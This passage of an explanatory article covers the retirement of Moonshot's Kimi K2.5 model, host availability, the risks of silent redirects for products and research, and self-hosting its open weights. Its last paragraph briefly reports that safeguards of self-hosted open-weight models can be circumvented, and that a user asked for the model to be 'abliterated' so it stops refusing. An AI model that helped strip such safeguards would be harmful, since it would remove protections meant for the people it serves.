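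| Alibaba Cloud, the version run by Moonshot | Probably ended | Listed in late August |
| Moonshot's API | Ended | October |
| Kimi.com and the Kimi app | Not offered | November |
| Kimi Code | Not offered | Current model list |

A listing that is a few months old is weak evidence that a host still offers a model. Microsoft had K2.5 in its catalogue in July, but hosts can drop a model at short notice, so a customer would have to check whether it is still available there.

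Continued access depends partly on who runs the model. Alibaba Cloud lists Moonshot as the company that processes requests to *kimi/kimi-k2.5*, so that service could hardly outlast Moonshot's own unless Moonshot kept some servers running for it. Amazon kept offering K2.5 after Moonshot stopped, so its service evidently doesn't depend on Moonshot's servers.

Amazon isn't a full substitute for the retired API, however, because of its 16K output limit and lack of video input.

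K2.5 also survives in Cursor's Composer 2.5, but Cursor changed the weights too much for that model to stand in for the original.

### An error or a different model

An error is easy to notice. If a shop's chatbot depends on K2.5 and the host returns a 404, the chatbot stops answering and the developer soon finds out why. A developer who missed the retirement notice may have an outage until somebody changes and tests the code. Switching models in advance avoids this, as does having the application try a second model whenever the first fails.

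A redirect avoids the outage too, and for many products it is the better choice. Most customers of a shop's chatbot, for example, won't care whether K2.5 or K2.6 answers them. But at Moonshot's prices, the cost of the 30-call bug fix described earlier would rise from $0.28 to $0.43, and a developer who missed the notice might not learn of the increase until the invoice arrived.

Some features can also break without producing an error. According to Cloudflare's migration notes, K2.6 on Cloudflare uses a different name for the setting that controls thinking and returns its reasoning in `reasoning` instead of `reasoning_content`. Unless Cloudflare translated the old names for redirected requests, thinking could have turned back on in an application that had disabled it, and an agent that sends its earlier reasoning back with each tool result would have looked in the old field and sent no reasoning.

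The new model may also behave differently in ways that matter to the product. Suppose a hospital spent two months checking K2.5's summaries of patients' records before letting doctors use them. After a redirect, the doctors would be reading summaries from a model that nobody at the hospital had checked. K2.6 might well be better on average, but it could make mistakes that the staff hadn't learned to look for, so an error message would be safer for this hospital than a redirect.

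A redirect is worse still for a scientific study. K2.5 and K2.6 have the same architecture but different weights, and SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's scores for them on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, as 50.7% and 58.6%. If a researcher measured K2.5 on Cloudflare on May 29, wrote new instructions for the model and measured it again on May 31, the score could rise by almost eight points even if the instructions had no effect. If the redirect came halfway through a single test, the result would be about 55%, which isn't the score of either model.

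An error would interrupt the same study, but the researcher would know that all the results so far came from K2.5. They could finish on another host, though differences between hosts can also change the scores. To catch a redirect, researchers can save the model name returned with each reply, which helps only if the host reports it accurately. They can also repeat a few fixed questions throughout the study and watch for a sudden change in the answers. A single changed answer is weak evidence of a redirect, because the model's output is partly random.

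### What the weights change

Moonshot retired its older moonshot-v1 models on the same day as K2.5. It doesn't appear to have published the moonshot-v1 weights, so no other company could offer those models once Moonshot and any partners stopped. K2.5's users could still access it through Amazon, ask Baseten for a dedicated deployment or run the model themselves.

Someone with the files can keep using exactly the same model, under the licence that came with it, as long as they have hardware that can run it. The copy would still work if Moonshot changed its prices, went bankrupt or came under pressure from a government.

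This is particularly useful for research. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, usually has to test American companies' models through those companies' services. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It also reproduced two of the developer's scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A laboratory could do the same with K2.5 in 2030, even after every host has dropped it.

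To be able to repeat an experiment, a laboratory should store the chat template, the software version and the settings it used, as well as the weights. All of this fits on an ordinary drive, so the laboratory can rent a large server just for the few days it needs one, which costs far less than keeping the model running all the time.

Anyone who keeps a private copy also has to maintain it. According to SemiAnalysis, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, which share K2.5's architecture, work with Hugging Face's Transformers library from version 4.57.1 up to but not including 5.0.0. K2.5 probably has a similar limit. Its users may eventually have to choose between keeping old software that no longer gets security fixes and adapting Moonshot's code to a newer version.

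New hardware can also cause problems. One user reported on Moonshot AI's discussion page that neither vLLM nor SGLang could run the INT4 files on NVIDIA's GB10 chip. Others posted fixes for the tokenizer and for an error in the vision encoder. With a paid API, the host's engineers handle these problems. For now, people who run K2.5 themselves benefit from work on K2.6 and K2.7 Code, since the same software runs all three. That help will probably end as people move to K3, which has a different design.

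### Copies that Moonshot cannot recall

The same permanence prevents Moonshot from correcting a model that people have already downloaded. When it fixed K2.5's chat template, it could update its own API for every customer at once, but some people who had downloaded the files may never have heard about the fix.

That fault was minor, and users had good reason to want the correction. If a more serious one were found, such as dangerous advice about medicines or private records in the training data, Moonshot could publish a corrected version and ask people to install it, but it couldn't make them do so. Deleting the original from Hugging Face wouldn't remove it from other people's machines. At least one full copy is also online under the account of a user called PT68, and several organisations have published converted versions.

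Hosts can limit some of this harm by filtering requests or dropping the model, but neither measure affects someone who runs a private copy. CAISI says of open-weight models in general that their safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist prompts designed to bypass them. On K2.5's discussion page, a user asked for someone to "abliterate" the model, which means altering its weights so that it stops refusing requests. The request does not show whether anyone made such a version or how well it worked.
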